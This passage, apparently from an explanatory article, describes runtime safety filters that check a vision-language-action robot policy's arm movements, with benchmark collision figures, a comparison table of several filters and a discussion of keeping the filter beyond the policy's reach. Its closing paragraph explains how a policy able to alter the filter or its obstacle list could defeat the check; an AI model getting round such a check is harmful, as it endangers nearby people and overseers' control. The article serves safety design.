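π0.5 produces a short sequence of movements at a time, and the filter turns this sequence into a path for the arm to follow. If the path conflicts with the safety condition, the arm leaves the path. The filter runs faster than the model, so it can respond to a hand that enters the scene while the arm is carrying out a sequence.

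On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs. With the filter, it avoided them in 91.2% and also completed more tasks, likely partly because a collision often ruins the task. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm with people and moving obstacles nearby.

Collisions still occurred in almost 9% of the simulated runs. The proof covers only runs that meet its conditions, which include cameras that never make an obstacle look smaller than it is and motors that follow the filtered command closely. So in the runs with collisions, either a condition failed or the benchmark counted a contact that the proof doesn't cover. A filter with a mathematical guarantee still needs testing, mainly to measure how often its assumptions fail.

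Wilkinson and colleagues say that VLSA, an earlier filter for VLA models, protects only the end-effector and assumes a static scene. The table compares what each filter for robot arms covers.

| Filter | Links | Held objects | People and moving obstacles | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMTD | All | Not in the tested version | No, treats them as fixed during each plan | A conservative size and position for every obstacle |
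| SARA shield | All | Only if someone adds them to the model | Yes, people up to 1.6 m/s | Positions of people, within a known error |
| VLSA | End-effector only | No | No | Positions of fixed obstacles |
| VLPSA | All | Yes, if held rigidly inside the assumed shape | Yes | Obstacle shapes that are never too small |

All of these filters have to let the robot touch the objects it works with. For the gripper to pick up a cup, the filter has to stop treating the cup as an obstacle. If the AI model decides which object is the target, a mistake can remove the protection from the wrong object.

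### Separate filters or safer training?

Developers can try to train a policy to behave safely instead of filtering its commands. Wilkinson and colleagues mention several methods, including training on safe demonstrations and adding constraints to training. A developer can also train a separate model to predict which situations lead to trouble.

Training can deal with harms that are hard to express as distances. A geometric filter can keep the arm away from a shelf, but it has no distance to enforce for a rule like "don't move the can that the bottle is resting on". A well-trained policy may also plan a safe route from the start, whereas a filter can leave the arm stuck if the policy keeps commanding a path through an obstacle.

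But only test runs can show whether the training worked, and they cover only the model version and scenes tested. The argument for a filter depends instead on the robot, the sensors and the brakes. A filter is therefore the better choice for a limit that has to hold whatever the model does, and training is useful for everything the filter can't express.

Filters often reduce task success or speed somewhat. ARMTD stopped short of the goal in 16 of 100 random scenes, and SARA shield reduced the robot's movement by about 7%, compared with about 41% for dynamic separation monitoring.

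Better proposals can recover much of this loss. In ARMTD's seven hard tasks, changing the program that suggested the targets raised the number of completed tasks from zero to five. The safety check stayed the same, and there were no collisions with either program. Developers can therefore train the policy to propose movements that the filter will accept, without relying on that training for safety.

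A filter is separate from the policy only if the policy's software can't change it or the information it uses. Its code, settings and list of obstacles need the same protection as the safety controller. In Dwedar and colleagues' system, the language model has no authority over the motors, but the reachability check relies on obstacles that a vision-language model reports. If one model both moved the arm and reported the obstacles, a single mistake could send the arm toward a person and leave that person out of the check. Independent depth sensors, or a fixed zone that the arm may never enter, would still protect the person.
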